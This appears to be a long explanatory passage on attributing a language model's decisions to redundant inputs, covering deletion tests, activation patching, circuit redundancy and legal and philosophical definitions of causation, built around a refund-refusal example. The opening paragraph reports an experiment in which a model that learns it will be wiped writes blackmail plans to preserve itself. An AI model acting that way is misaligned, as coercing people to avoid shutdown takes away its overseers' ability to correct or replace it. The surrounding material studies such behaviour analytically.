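The stricter measure selects runs by what happens after the deletion, which is a weakness. A model already heading towards a polite farewell has no reason to write a blackmail plan, so the absence of a plan can be a consequence of the decision as well as a cause. This selection may account for part of the high score for plans. It is a less plausible explanation for the low score for self-preservation, since it would normally make a sentence look more important. However, the low score applies only to written sentences. The model could still read in the emails that it would be wiped, and it could have responded to that threat without writing about survival. Macar and colleagues don't regard the finding as definitive.

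A model's written reasoning can also preserve information after the experimenter deletes it from the prompt. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they selected a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of that chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times from each starting point.

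The model gave the hinted answer more often as more sentences were moved, and the increase was usually gradual. An experimenter who deletes a hint but keeps the reasoning that followed it would therefore underestimate the hint's effect. To control for this, the experimenter can delete the hint and have the model reason again from the beginning.

The same thing can happen when a model assesses job candidates. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B assess eight résumés under different names and grouped similar sentences in its reasoning. Differences in which sentences appeared accounted statistically for an average of 77.5 per cent of the gap between Black female and White male candidates, although the link was significant for only five of the eight résumés. The influential sentences were about ordinary matters, such as whether a candidate was too senior for the job. Deleting the name after the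 model had written these sentences would leave much of the name's influence in place.

### What a null result means

If the assistant still refuses after the shop deletes A and B, the written rule was unnecessary for the refusal, though the assistant may still have used it. A shop that wants to allow 60 days cannot rely on deleting the old rule, because the assistant may remember it. The shop has to state the new rule and check that the assistant follows it.

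If a language model makes the same hiring decision after an applicant's name is removed, that shows only that the name was unnecessary for the decision. An employer cannot treat it as evidence that race had no influence, because the applicant's college or a language they speak may also have indicated their race. Changing all the known cues together is a better test, but it can still miss cues that nobody has identified.

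If deleting a reasoning step once leaves the outcome unchanged, that result means little unless the experimenter checks whether the model restated the idea afterward. If the outcome also stays the same in runs where the idea never returns, the written step probably had little effect, but the information in the prompt that led to it may still have mattered.

A deletion that changes the decision is easier to interpret, as long as it hasn't disrupted the text in some other way. If removing A and B turns the refusal into a refund, then nothing the model remembered, inferred or wrote again was enough to keep the refusal, and neither were any backup components inside the network.

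## Can the model's internals show which of two sufficient inputs it used?

Three possible versions of the shop's assistant would produce the same eight rows of the refund table, so no deletion can tell them apart. The first looks for the rule in the system instruction (A) and reads the policy page (B) only if A is missing. The second checks B first and reads A only if B is missing. The third always reads both.

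The three versions differ in the steps between the prompt and the answer, which a researcher with a copy of the model can record and change. A language model processes text in layers and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In each layer, *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, and *neurons* transform the numbers for one token at a time. The numbers a head or neuron produces on a particular prompt are its *activations*.

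### Activation patching in both directions

*Activation patching* overwrites some of a model's activations in one run with activations saved from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one component's activations with the saved ones, and sees how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, this identifies the components that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead identify the components that handle the language.

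Setting activations to zero is simpler but can mislead. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) zeroed 12 selected neurons in a small Qwen model, which reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 per cent. Giving the same neurons their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, with no sign that the signal carried information about the particular city.

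Patching can go in two directions. *Noising* puts altered activations into a normal run to see what breaks the behaviour, which tests whether a component is necessary. *Denoising* puts normal activations into an altered run to see what restores the behaviour, which tests whether a component is sufficient. They are the internal counterparts of the removal test and the keep-only test, respectively.

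Heimersheim and Nanda use a hypothetical circuit to show why the direction matters. In this circuit, two heads, P and Q, send signals to a third component, R, and only R affects the output.

| How R combines the signals | Alter P only | Alter P and Q | Restore P only | Restore P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both (AND) | behaviour lost | behaviour lost | not restored | restored |
| Needs either (OR) | behaviour kept | behaviour lost | restored | restored |

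Noising one component at a time finds both heads in the AND case and neither in the OR case. Denoising one at a time does the reverse, and it works for any number of redundant heads. If five heads are each sufficient for R, noising any four has no effect, but noising all five and then restoring any one brings R back.

To study the refund refusal, an experimenter could use an altered prompt that replaces both statements of the 30-day rule with neutral text of the same length and leaves the order record alone. Restoring the activations that carry A, or those that carry B, should then bring back the refusal. If the altered prompt also lacks the order record, restoring A's activations alone will not bring it back. Changing "30 days" to "60 days" in both places would cause a different problem for noising. Altering P alone would make it carry "60 days" while Q still carried "30 days", so the experiment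 would test how the model handles a conflict.

Denoising a late component can also give a misleading answer. In another invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head brings information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because the neuron's saved activation was computed from both words. Similarly, restoring a late component of the shop's assistant could bring back the refusal without showing which statement supplied the rule.

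### Mueller's argument that researchers miss redundant components

Most studies of a model's internals alter one component at a time, usually by noising. Mueller argued in 2024 that such studies therefore systematically miss redundant components. Some of the many neurons in a layer are likely to have similar effects. Developers can also remove parts of a model, or train a smaller one to imitate it, with little loss of performance, which suggests that much of the network is redundant.

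In Mueller's example, either of two neurons can raise a third neuron's activity close to the level that produces the behaviour. Activating both raises it only slightly further, so removing either one makes little difference. The two neurons may still have different roles. One might respond to geographical terms and the other to political terms, though both could help the model predict the name of a country. Testing more varied prompts could reveal the difference.

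Mueller thinks that this kind of overdetermination is harder to find than preemption, in which one component cancels the other's effect. In preemption, a researcher can remove a component already known to matter and see which others begin to affect the output, but in overdetermination there may be no known component to start from. He also writes that simple removal would find the first component in preemption, but this is true only if its backup is imperfect, because a perfect backup would leave the output unchanged.

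Early evidence of preemption came from GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, *backup heads* that had been mostly inactive took over. Other researchers called such compensation the *Hydra effect*. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, later components made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. The remaining 30 per cent was usually enough to show that the disabled component had mattered.

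One objection is that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many to search. Mueller answers that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so a search would disproportionately miss those kinds. Another objection is that effects in neural networks come in degrees, so a redundant component should still have some measurable effect. Mueller replies that this effect may be very small, and that researchers usually discard anything below a cut-off.

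Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where he expected effects to usually add up. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete causal account of n components requires 2ⁿ runs, which makes an exhaustive check infeasible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so checking the heads alone would take about 2 × 10⁴³ runs. Mueller recommended activating inactive components as well as disabling active ones, and testing new methods on toy models built with known redundancy.

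### AND, OR and ADDER gates

A *circuit* is the part of a network that performs a particular task, made up of components and the connections, or *edges*, between them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies edges by how the receiving component combines its incoming signals. An AND gate needs all of them, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each signal contributes its own amount.

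Simple arithmetic can produce AND, OR and ADDER gates. Let x be the number of signals present, out of two, and let ReLU(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula ReLU(x − 1) is 1 only when both signals are present, so it is an AND gate. The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 1 when either or both signals are present, so it is an OR gate. An ADDER gate outputs ReLU(x).

Existing search methods mostly use noising, and they handle OR gates in different ways. ACDC removes edges one by one and restores those whose removal changes the output, so it keeps one edge of an OR gate. Which one it keeps depends on the order of removal, as in backward deletion of input text. Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep while penalising large circuits, so it also keeps only one, because a second adds nothing. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each edge while all the others stay in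 place, so it finds neither edge of the OR gate.

A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the model's output by itself, and *complete* if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. The smallest faithful circuit contains every edge of each AND gate but only one edge of each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit contains every edge of each OR gate but only one edge of each AND gate. The smallest faithful circuit corresponds to a minimal sufficient set of inputs, and the smallest complete circuit corresponds to a minimal flip set.

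Chen and colleagues searched for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They labeled edges found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. They tested the labels in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They removed one or two edges of the same type leading into a receiving component, repeated this 30 times for each receiver, and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. For AND gates, removing two edges had about the same effect as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

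This test is partly circular because the labels already depend on how the output responds when a single edge is altered or restored. If only two edges mattered, those responses would determine the test's results. But the test also checks whether the same pattern appears at individual receivers when the rest of the network runs normally.

The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If denoising returns many more edges than noising, the method will mislabel some ADDER edges as OR. Chen and colleagues compared a 100-edge noising circuit with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges and found the labels acceptable when the sizes were about equal. But if the sizes are exactly equal, the method must label equal numbers of edges AND and OR, whatever the model contains, so it can't show which type is more common.

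Chen and colleagues also tested whether repeated searches find the same circuit. They ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair of circuits differed. Circuits from the combined method always differed less than those from noising alone. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the name task, the combined method reduced the average difference by 21.8 edges with ACDC, 89.6 with Edge Pruning and 4.7 with EAP. This would be expected if noising picks an arbitrary edge from each OR gate. For Edge Pruning, however, the combined method averages the results of two searches, which would reduce random variation even in a model without OR gates.

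Removing the combined circuits damaged performance more than removing the noising circuits, so the combined circuits were more complete. But the two types were about equally faithful, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is largely theoretical.

Chen and colleagues found that OR gates almost always received signals from components with the same function, while AND gates combined different functions. This provides part of the evidence Mueller found lacking, because it identifies apparently interchangeable components in a real language model. Cutting the edge from one sender leaves the other sender's output unchanged, unless that other sender comes later in the network and depends on the receiver. The result therefore fits overdetermination better than a backup that becomes active only after a failure. It isn't conclusive, because Chen and colleagues measured the final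 output, and later components might have repaired the damage. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which supports Mueller's expectation that effects usually add up.

### Tests on newer and larger models

*The Kinetics of Training (2026)* has some of the clearest evidence that redundancy grows with model size and training. It removed attention heads from models of four sizes to find which ones were needed for copying text. At the end of training, no single head met the paper's criterion for being needed in the models with 410 million or 1 billion parameters. The smallest group whose removal destroyed copying grew from one or two heads in models that were small or early in training to three in large, fully trained ones. These results do not show whether the heads normally worked at the same time or replaced one another only after a removal.

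Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that models have several interchangeable circuits that are all active in normal use. They returned to GPT-2 and looked for circuits that could choose the right name with every other edge set to zero, penalising each new circuit for overlapping with earlier ones. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that were always correct and shared only 96 edges. But removing either one from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46 per cent, even though over 90 per cent of the other's edges remained. If the circuits were redundant, the model would have stayed accurate without one of them. Each circuit is sufficient, but the model may need some of the edges they share.

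They also identified three edges that form a single route through the network. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy above 99 per cent, while removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. Spare routes alone don't explain the second drop, because cutting one edge should already close this route, yet the result looks like a threshold pattern in which any two of the three edges are enough. Guessing between two names would give 50 per cent, so the cuts pushed the model towards the wrong name. Setting edges to zero may have disrupted the model in some other way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us? (2026)* offers some reassurance about this technique, as it found that zeroing components and replacing them with their average activations caused highly correlated losses of accuracy.

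Yavuz studied redundancy among neurons in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is identifying the main character, Simba. When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 chosen neurons with their activations from a question about the main character, the models answered "Simba" instead. Similar replacements changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 model-question pairs, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

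Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. If altering either subset changes "Scar" to "Simba", each is a flip set for "Scar", and the original answer depended on something in both. The two subsets are redundant only as causes of the new answer, because either would have been enough for "Simba" when all 12 neurons carry activations from the question about the main character.

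A formula that added the neurons' separate effects explained about 84 to 90 per cent of the variation among subsets, depending on the model. Non-overlapping subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred its original answer, and in 4 of the 13 others. However, Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the data. Both results are consistent with additive effects that look redundant once they are large enough to cross a threshold.

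*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models (2026)* found no sign of a backup for the circuit that models use to represent whether something is animate. The study removed this circuit from four models, including Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and searched the rest of each network for a replacement. The best replacement had a faithfulness of 0.0004, whereas the original circuits had to reach at least 0.85. This is evidence against a separate backup circuit, but the removed circuit could have contained several redundant components. Removing it would also have disabled any second route that depended on its later stages.

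*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks (2026)* proposes a test for whether a component in a known circuit has a substitute outside it. If it does, removing the component should do more damage when the circuit runs alone than in the full model. The test detected redundancy in a toy model designed to have it and gave preliminary evidence of redundancy in one real case.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that different circuits could explain the same behaviour in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It also cites a 2024 report of interchangeable parallel circuits in Llama-2 7B, the largest model for which any of these studies mentions such evidence. So there is good evidence of redundancy inside language models, but weaker evidence, especially for large models, that two active components are each enough to produce an ordinary answer. These experiments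 also examine a model's components, while the refund question is about two passages in its prompt.

### Blocking attention to one copy

Attention is the only way information moves between tokens inside the model, so an experimenter can stop later tokens from receiving information from a passage by setting their attention weights on that passage to zero. The passage stays in the prompt, so the other tokens keep their positions. The experimenter can also choose which layers and which later tokens to block.

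If the experimenter blocks only the last token before the answer from attending to the system instruction (A), the assistant may still use A, because tokens in the policy page could already have attended to it and passed its content on. Closing these indirect routes would require blocking every later token from attending to A. That is close to deleting A, so it has the same problem as the removal test.

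Blocking is more useful when the experimenter also measures the signal from each copy. Suppose a signal of 0.9 is enough for the assistant to apply the 30-day rule. The table shows, with invented numbers, three ways the assistant might use A and B.

| How the assistant uses the copies | Signal from A normally | Signal from B normally | Signal from B with A blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses A and keeps B in reserve | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
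| Reads A and B with separate heads | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Divides one head's attention between A and B | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

The assistant refuses in every case, but the signals differ. In the first row, B does nothing until A is blocked, which is preemption. In the second, both copies are active and each supplies enough signal to cause the refusal on its own, which is overdetermination. In the third, each copy supplies part of the signal, and B's part grows when A is blocked.

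A strong signal from a passage doesn't prove that the assistant used that passage to decide on the refusal. For example, an attention head might take the 30-day rule from B, and take from A only the information that the text is a system instruction. To check what the signal does, the experimenter has to alter it in a normal run and restore it in a run without the rule.

### Tracing the path from each copy

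*Path patching* changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest of the first component's connections alone. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish a component that affects the output directly from one that works through an intermediate component. In the refund case, an experimenter could use it to find out whether A's content reaches the answer directly or through the tokens of the policy page:

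1. Replace A with neutral text of the same length, run the model, and save its activations.
2. Run the original prompt, but use the saved activations for what the last token reads from A. Leave everything that the policy page reads from A unchanged.
3. Run the original prompt again, this time changing only what the policy page reads from A.
4. Compare how the two changes affect the signal that carries the rule and the probability of refusal.

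If B is also sufficient, the model may still refuse after either change, so the experimenter also needs to start from a prompt without either statement and restore one path at a time. This shows which paths can carry the rule, but the experimenter needs measurements like those in the table above to tell which of them carried it in the original run.

Testing each link in a path separately also doesn't show that the whole path matters. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him and survives because he ducked, but who would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, A might change a head's activity and that head might affect the refusal, yet the refusal might not depend on A. The head could carry information about both the rule's source and its content, with only the source information coming from A and only the content information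 affecting the decision.

### Making the copies disagree

An experimenter can also make the two statements disagree by changing one to 60 days, which would allow the refund. The table shows four policies the assistant might follow.

| Days in A | Days in B | Follow A | Follow B | Use the stricter rule | Use the more generous rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
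| 30 | 60 | refuse | grant | refuse | grant |
| 60 | 30 | grant | refuse | refuse | grant |
| 60 | 60 | grant | grant | grant | grant |

Editing only B to 60 days gives the second row. If the assistant refuses, it could be following the system instruction or applying the stricter rule. Swapping the numbers, as in the third row, separates these two explanations.

Suppose the assistant follows A in both conflicts. As with conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory, this doesn't prove that it used A when the two statements agreed. It might normally take the number of days from B, the policy page, compare it with A, the system instruction, and switch to A only if they differ. Another assistant might always take the number from A and use B only when A is missing. Both assistants would give the same answers in all four rows and in every deletion test, although they get the number from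 different places when the statements agree.

A smaller edit can avoid a conflict over the decision. If A sets a limit of 30 days and B sets a limit of 40, both require a refusal for an order that is 45 days old. The experimenter can then check which number the model carries forward or mentions in its explanation, but the model might still respond to the difference between the numbers. Giving both statements the same number in different wording is less intrusive. However, if the assistant repeats A's wording, that only shows where it got the words, because it could have used both statements to decide.

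Experimenters can combine this test with activation patching. If the same signal carries A's number to the answer in both the conflicting and the original prompts, and B's signal is absent from the original run, there is good reason to think the assistant used A there. If the number reaches the answer by a different path in the original run, the conflicting prompt is weak evidence of which copy the assistant used.

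### When the model merges the copies

The model may sometimes use both copies of the rule. An attention head gives each token a score s, converts it to eˢ, and divides by the sum of these values to get the token's share of attention. For simplicity, treat each statement of the rule as one token with eˢ = 9, and suppose the values for the rest of the prompt add up to 1. A single statement then gets 9/10 of the attention, or 0.90. If both are present, each gets 9/19, or about 0.47, and together they get about 0.95.

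If both statements supply the same information, the head's output contains nearly as much of it with one statement present as with both. Removing one statement lowers the amount from 0.95 to 0.90, and removing both lowers it to 0. The head therefore behaves much like an OR gate without needing a backup. Once the head adds the two contributions, no later computation in the network can recover which part came from which statement.

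The copies can also merge in sequence. Tokens in the policy page can attend to the system instruction before the last token attends to the policy page. The information that reaches the last token may then depend on both statements, even if that token never attends to A directly. Blocking attention only from the last token would suggest that the assistant had used B alone, while path patching might show that A had influenced the information taken from the policy page.

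In such cases, an experimenter can describe how much each copy contributed and whether either would have been enough alone, but there is no single answer to which copy the assistant used.

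## What may be said about the cause when several inputs were each enough?

If the customer complains, the shop may want to state what caused the refusal. The refund table shows exactly how the decision depends on the system instruction (A), the policy page (B) and the order record (C). It doesn't settle whether A was a cause, because the assistant would have refused without A. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for such cases. C is a cause under every test, but the results for A and B differ.

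### The but-for test

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The removal test applies the same question to a prompt. A and B fail this test, and C passes because the assistant would have granted the refund without the order record.

The test gives an odd result when two hunters fire fatal shots at the same moment. Neither hunter seems to have caused the death, because the victim would have died from the other's shot anyway. American courts have not accepted this conclusion, and have held both people responsible when they negligently started fires that merged and either fire alone would have burned down the house.

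The but-for test works when applied to the pair. If neither shot had been fired, the victim would have lived, and if neither A nor B had been present, the assistant would have granted the refund. Set-level masking measures this dependence on the pair, but it leaves open what to call each member.

### Parts of a sufficient set

In 1965 the philosopher John Mackie proposed that a cause is typically an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In his example, a short circuit sets fire to a house. The short circuit is not enough without flammable material nearby. The two together are enough, but they are not necessary, because lightning or an arsonist could also start a fire.

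A is an INUS condition. It does not produce a refusal alone, but {A, C} does, and {A, C} would not be enough without A. {A, C} is not necessary either, because {B, C} also produces a refusal. B and C are INUS conditions for the same reasons. If C is treated as a background condition, A becomes sufficient by itself and "insufficient" no longer applies, although A's role in the decision is the same.

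A condition can appear sufficient because it regularly accompanies the real cause. Suppose the shop's software tags every order older than 30 days as "late", and the assistant ignores the tag. In the shop's records, every prompt with the tag and the 30-day rule led to a refusal, so the tag looks like part of a sufficient condition. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, discusses a distinction that deals with this problem. *Lawful* sufficiency requires only that the result follow logically from the conditions, while *causal* sufficiency requires that it follow through laws that run from cause to effect. With a language model, an experimenter can test for causal sufficiency by running the prompt with the tag and the rule but without the order record. In this example, the assistant grants the refund, so the tag and the rule are not causally sufficient.

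The distinction comes from the legal scholar Richard Wright, who developed the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set") from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the result, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. A passes because of the set {A, C}, B because of {B, C}, and C because of either set. Both hunters' shots pass in the same way.

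In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) objects that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. In his example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea. Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for her death, which would make Claire a cause of it. Wright answers that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition does not make the set of conditions any more sufficient, because Pamela dies whether or not it holds.

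Beckers thinks the test can be saved with *structural equations*, which specify how each variable's value depends on the others. He reads each equation as a combination of causal laws. For the refund, the equation "refuse if C and (A or B)" contains one law that starts from A and C and another that starts from B and C. Showing that the poison killed Pamela would require following such laws step by step from the tea to her death, and the last step requires a living victim. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, also gives a version of NESS based on structural equations, with conditions under which it agrees with his own definition.

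This answer depends on knowing the intermediate steps. If the assistant took the rule from A and never used B, the path from B to the refusal was broken somewhere inside the model. The refund table leaves out those steps, so the NESS test applied to the table counts both A and B as causes, whichever one the assistant used.

NESS can also count a condition as a cause when every alternative to it would have contributed to the same result. Suppose the prompt has a required field for the customer's country, which can be France or Spain, and both countries' rules forbid late refunds. The field determines which rule the assistant applies, so it belongs to a sufficient set whichever country it names. An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens excludes the field, because it requires a cause to satisfy NESS in the actual case and fail it in at least one alternative. A and B still count as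 causes, since the absence of a rule contributes nothing to a refusal. Beckers later weakened this requirement because it gave the wrong answer in cases of preemption.

### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Under both versions, one checks whether the outcome would depend on the suspected cause if other things had been different. With B deleted, the refusal depends on A, so A is a cause, and by the same test so is B. The outcome must also stay the same under the other changes as long as the suspected cause stays in place.

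Allowing changes to anything else leads to strange results. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Under both versions, the 17 supporters are causes of the victory and the 2 opponents are irrelevant. But if a third candidate was on the ballot and received no votes, the opponents become causes too. If eight supporters had switched to the third candidate, the result would have been 9–2–8. If one opponent had then switched to the third candidate as well, the top two would have tied 9–9, so the victory would have depended on that opponent's vote.

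Halpern (2015) proposes a stricter rule in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. The experimenter may change only the suspected cause, and may hold other things at their actual values. A test of A must therefore leave B in the prompt. Deleting A then has no effect, so A is not a cause by itself. Deleting both A and B changes the decision, and both deletions are needed. The cause is therefore A and B together, and each is *part of a cause*, while C is a cause by itself.

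If the analysis includes only the inputs and the decision, and inputs can only be kept or deleted, the causes under this definition are exactly the minimal flip sets, {C} and {A, B}. Under NESS, the causes are the members of the minimal sufficient sets, {A, C} and {B, C}. As long as adding text never undoes the decision, both approaches identify the same inputs as relevant and differ only in whether A counts as a cause or as part of one.

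The later definition can seem to understate A's role, since A was enough to produce the refusal given C. Halpern accepts that calling each unit a cause is arguably an advantage of the earlier versions. The later definition has the advantage of separating redundant units from units that are needed together. If the assistant needed both A and B to refuse, each would be a cause by itself. The terms can be confusing, because under the later definition a unit that was individually sufficient is only "part of a cause", while a unit that needed another unit is a full cause.

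The later definition can also count too many things as parts of causes. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that an assassin has decided not to poison. The antidote and the absence of poison are together a cause of the drinker's survival, because changing both would have killed him. Most people would not say that the antidote helped him survive. Halpern suggests considering only alternatives that are at least as normal as what happened, which would exclude a cup with poison and no antidote. Deletion experiments rarely raise this problem, since they remove text and don't add threats.

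### Why the answer depends on the variables

Including the steps between the prompt and the decision can change which inputs count as causes. Suppose the assistant takes the rule from A and turns to B only if A is missing. The analysis then has two more variables, "took the rule from A", which was true, and "took the rule from B", which was false. The later definition lets us hold the second variable at false while we delete A. The assistant then has no rule to apply and grants the refund, so A alone is a cause and B is not part of any cause. Halpern uses the same approach for Suzy and Billy, whose rocks reach the bottle one after the other.

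If the assistant takes the rule from both statements at once, the cause is again A and B together, even when those two variables are held at their actual values. The definition can therefore assign different causes to versions of the assistant that respond identically to every deletion, but to apply it, the analyst must already know which version is correct.

Adding variables to the analysis can change which events count as causes, even when nothing new has been learned about the mechanism. Halpern describes a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough to start it. If the analysis includes only those two events, they are jointly the cause. Adding variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both" makes each event a cause by itself. Adding only the "match only" variable makes the lightning the sole cause.

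An analyst could seemingly reach almost any conclusion by choosing the right variables. Halpern considers this an advantage of the approach, because people can then argue openly about which description of the situation is better. His reply is more convincing for language models than for forest fires, because researchers with access to a model can use the internal experiments described earlier to test whether a proposed variable corresponds to anything in the network. If it doesn't, a conclusion that depends on that variable is weak.

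### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. The *degree of responsibility* of a cause is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. The definition builds on the 2001 version, in which A and B are each causes.

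The refusal already depends on C, so k = 0 and C has a degree of 1. The refusal depends on A only after B is deleted, so k = 1 and A has a degree of 1/2. B also has a degree of 1/2. The following table compares the tests when the analysis includes only the inputs and the decision.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | not a cause | not a cause | cause |
| INUS | INUS condition | INUS condition | INUS condition |
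| NESS | cause | cause | cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | cause | cause | cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 | part of a cause | part of a cause | cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The degrees in the last row measure how close each unit is to being necessary. They are not shares of the decision, since they add up to 2. If the prompt stated the rule five times, each copy would have a degree of 1/5, compared with a Shapley value of 1/30, and C would still have a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election won by 11 votes to 0. Each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to change their votes before one vote could decide the result. In a 6–5 election, each of the winner's supporters has a degree of 1.

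The measure, which Halpern calls "admittedly a naive definition", counts changes regardless of how large or likely they are. He suggests alternatives, such as using 1/2ᵏ so that responsibility falls faster, giving variables different weights, or counting how many different changes would make a factor decisive. Experiments on human judgement offer some support for the basic idea. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a study by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. A version of the measure predicted how much responsibility participants assigned to each player better than a simple counterfactual test or the size of the player's error did. Halpern notes later evidence that people also consider how many ways a factor could have become decisive. These studies show how people assign responsibility, not how a language model reaches a decision.

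Responsibility can also depend on which changes are possible. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and a second dumps 60. If 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, the first company is a but-for cause. If the first company could only dump everything or nothing, the second is not a cause. If the first could have dumped 50 kilograms, the second company's 60 would have raised the total from 50 to 110, which is enough to kill the fish. Under the earlier definitions, the second company is then a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Halpern thinks the analysis should include the options the company really had, which depend on whether it had an on–off switch or a valve. Similarly, a mild instruction might affect a language model's decision only when a stronger one is weakened. Testing every combination of deletions would miss this,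 because deleting an instruction is different from weakening its wording.

When the mechanism is unknown, an analyst can average an input's degree of responsibility over the possible mechanisms, weighting each by how likely the analyst thinks it is. Chockler and Halpern call this average the *degree of blame*. Suppose an analyst thinks the assistant is equally likely to use A first, use B first, or always use both. A's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in the first case, 0 in the second, and 1/2 in the third, so its degree of blame is 1/3. This result depends on the analyst's beliefs as well as on the assistant. It is not a moral verdict, because the definitions leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken.

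### What each kind of evidence supports

Much of the disagreement disappears if an analyst reports what an experiment found instead of just calling an input "the cause". The table uses the refund example, with C in the background, and gives the strongest claim that each result supports if the deletions did not disrupt the text in some other way.

| Evidence | Strongest claim | Claim that goes too far |
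|---|---|---|
| Deleting A changes nothing | A was not necessary, given the rest of the prompt. | A played no part. |
| The assistant refuses with A but without B | A is enough for a refusal, given the background. | The assistant used A in the original run. |
| A and B have a negative interaction | Their joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects on this scale. | Each was enough. |
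| The assistant refuses with A, with B and with both, but not with neither | Either was enough, and the refusal depended on having at least one. | The assistant used both. |
| Deleting all known copies reverses the refusal | The refusal depended on this set of passages. | Every passage in the set mattered. |
| Deleting all known copies changes nothing | The known copies were not necessary, even as a group. | The rule played no part. |
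| Internal tests show that A's signal caused the refusal and B's was inactive | The assistant took the rule from A in this run. | Deleting A would have changed the decision. |
| Internal tests show that both signals were active and each was enough | The refusal was overdetermined by A and B. | A and B each contributed half. |

The claim in the fifth row is about a set of passages because deleting several together can change the decision even if some of them are irrelevant. Running the prompt with each passage alone, as described earlier, shows which of them were enough.

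When the model's answers vary between runs, the analyst should make claims about how often it gives each answer. "Deleting A changes nothing" then means that any change in those rates was too small for the experiment to detect, so the analyst should report how large a change could have gone undetected.

An accurate explanation of the refund decision would be, "The assistant refused because the order was 45 days old and the prompt contained a 30-day limit. The limit appeared in the system instruction and on the policy page, and either was enough." If nobody has examined the model's internals, the explanation should not specify which passage the assistant used.

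### Asking the model which input was enough

Asking the model would be much easier. In September 2026, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim tested whether models can correctly report which of two inputs was enough for their answers (*I Don't Miss You, but I Do*). They studied ten models that read both text and images: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, and eight open-weight Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models with 2 to 35 billion parameters. They turned off the models' extended reasoning in the main experiments.

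There were four tasks, each with two inputs:

- choosing a film's genres from its plot summary and poster (625 examples from 300 films);
- classifying a mathematical function by its symmetry from a formula and a graph (384 examples);
- finding the maximum flow through a network from a table of numbers and a drawing (128 examples);
- answering a question about a driving scene from two sets of three camera views (55 examples).

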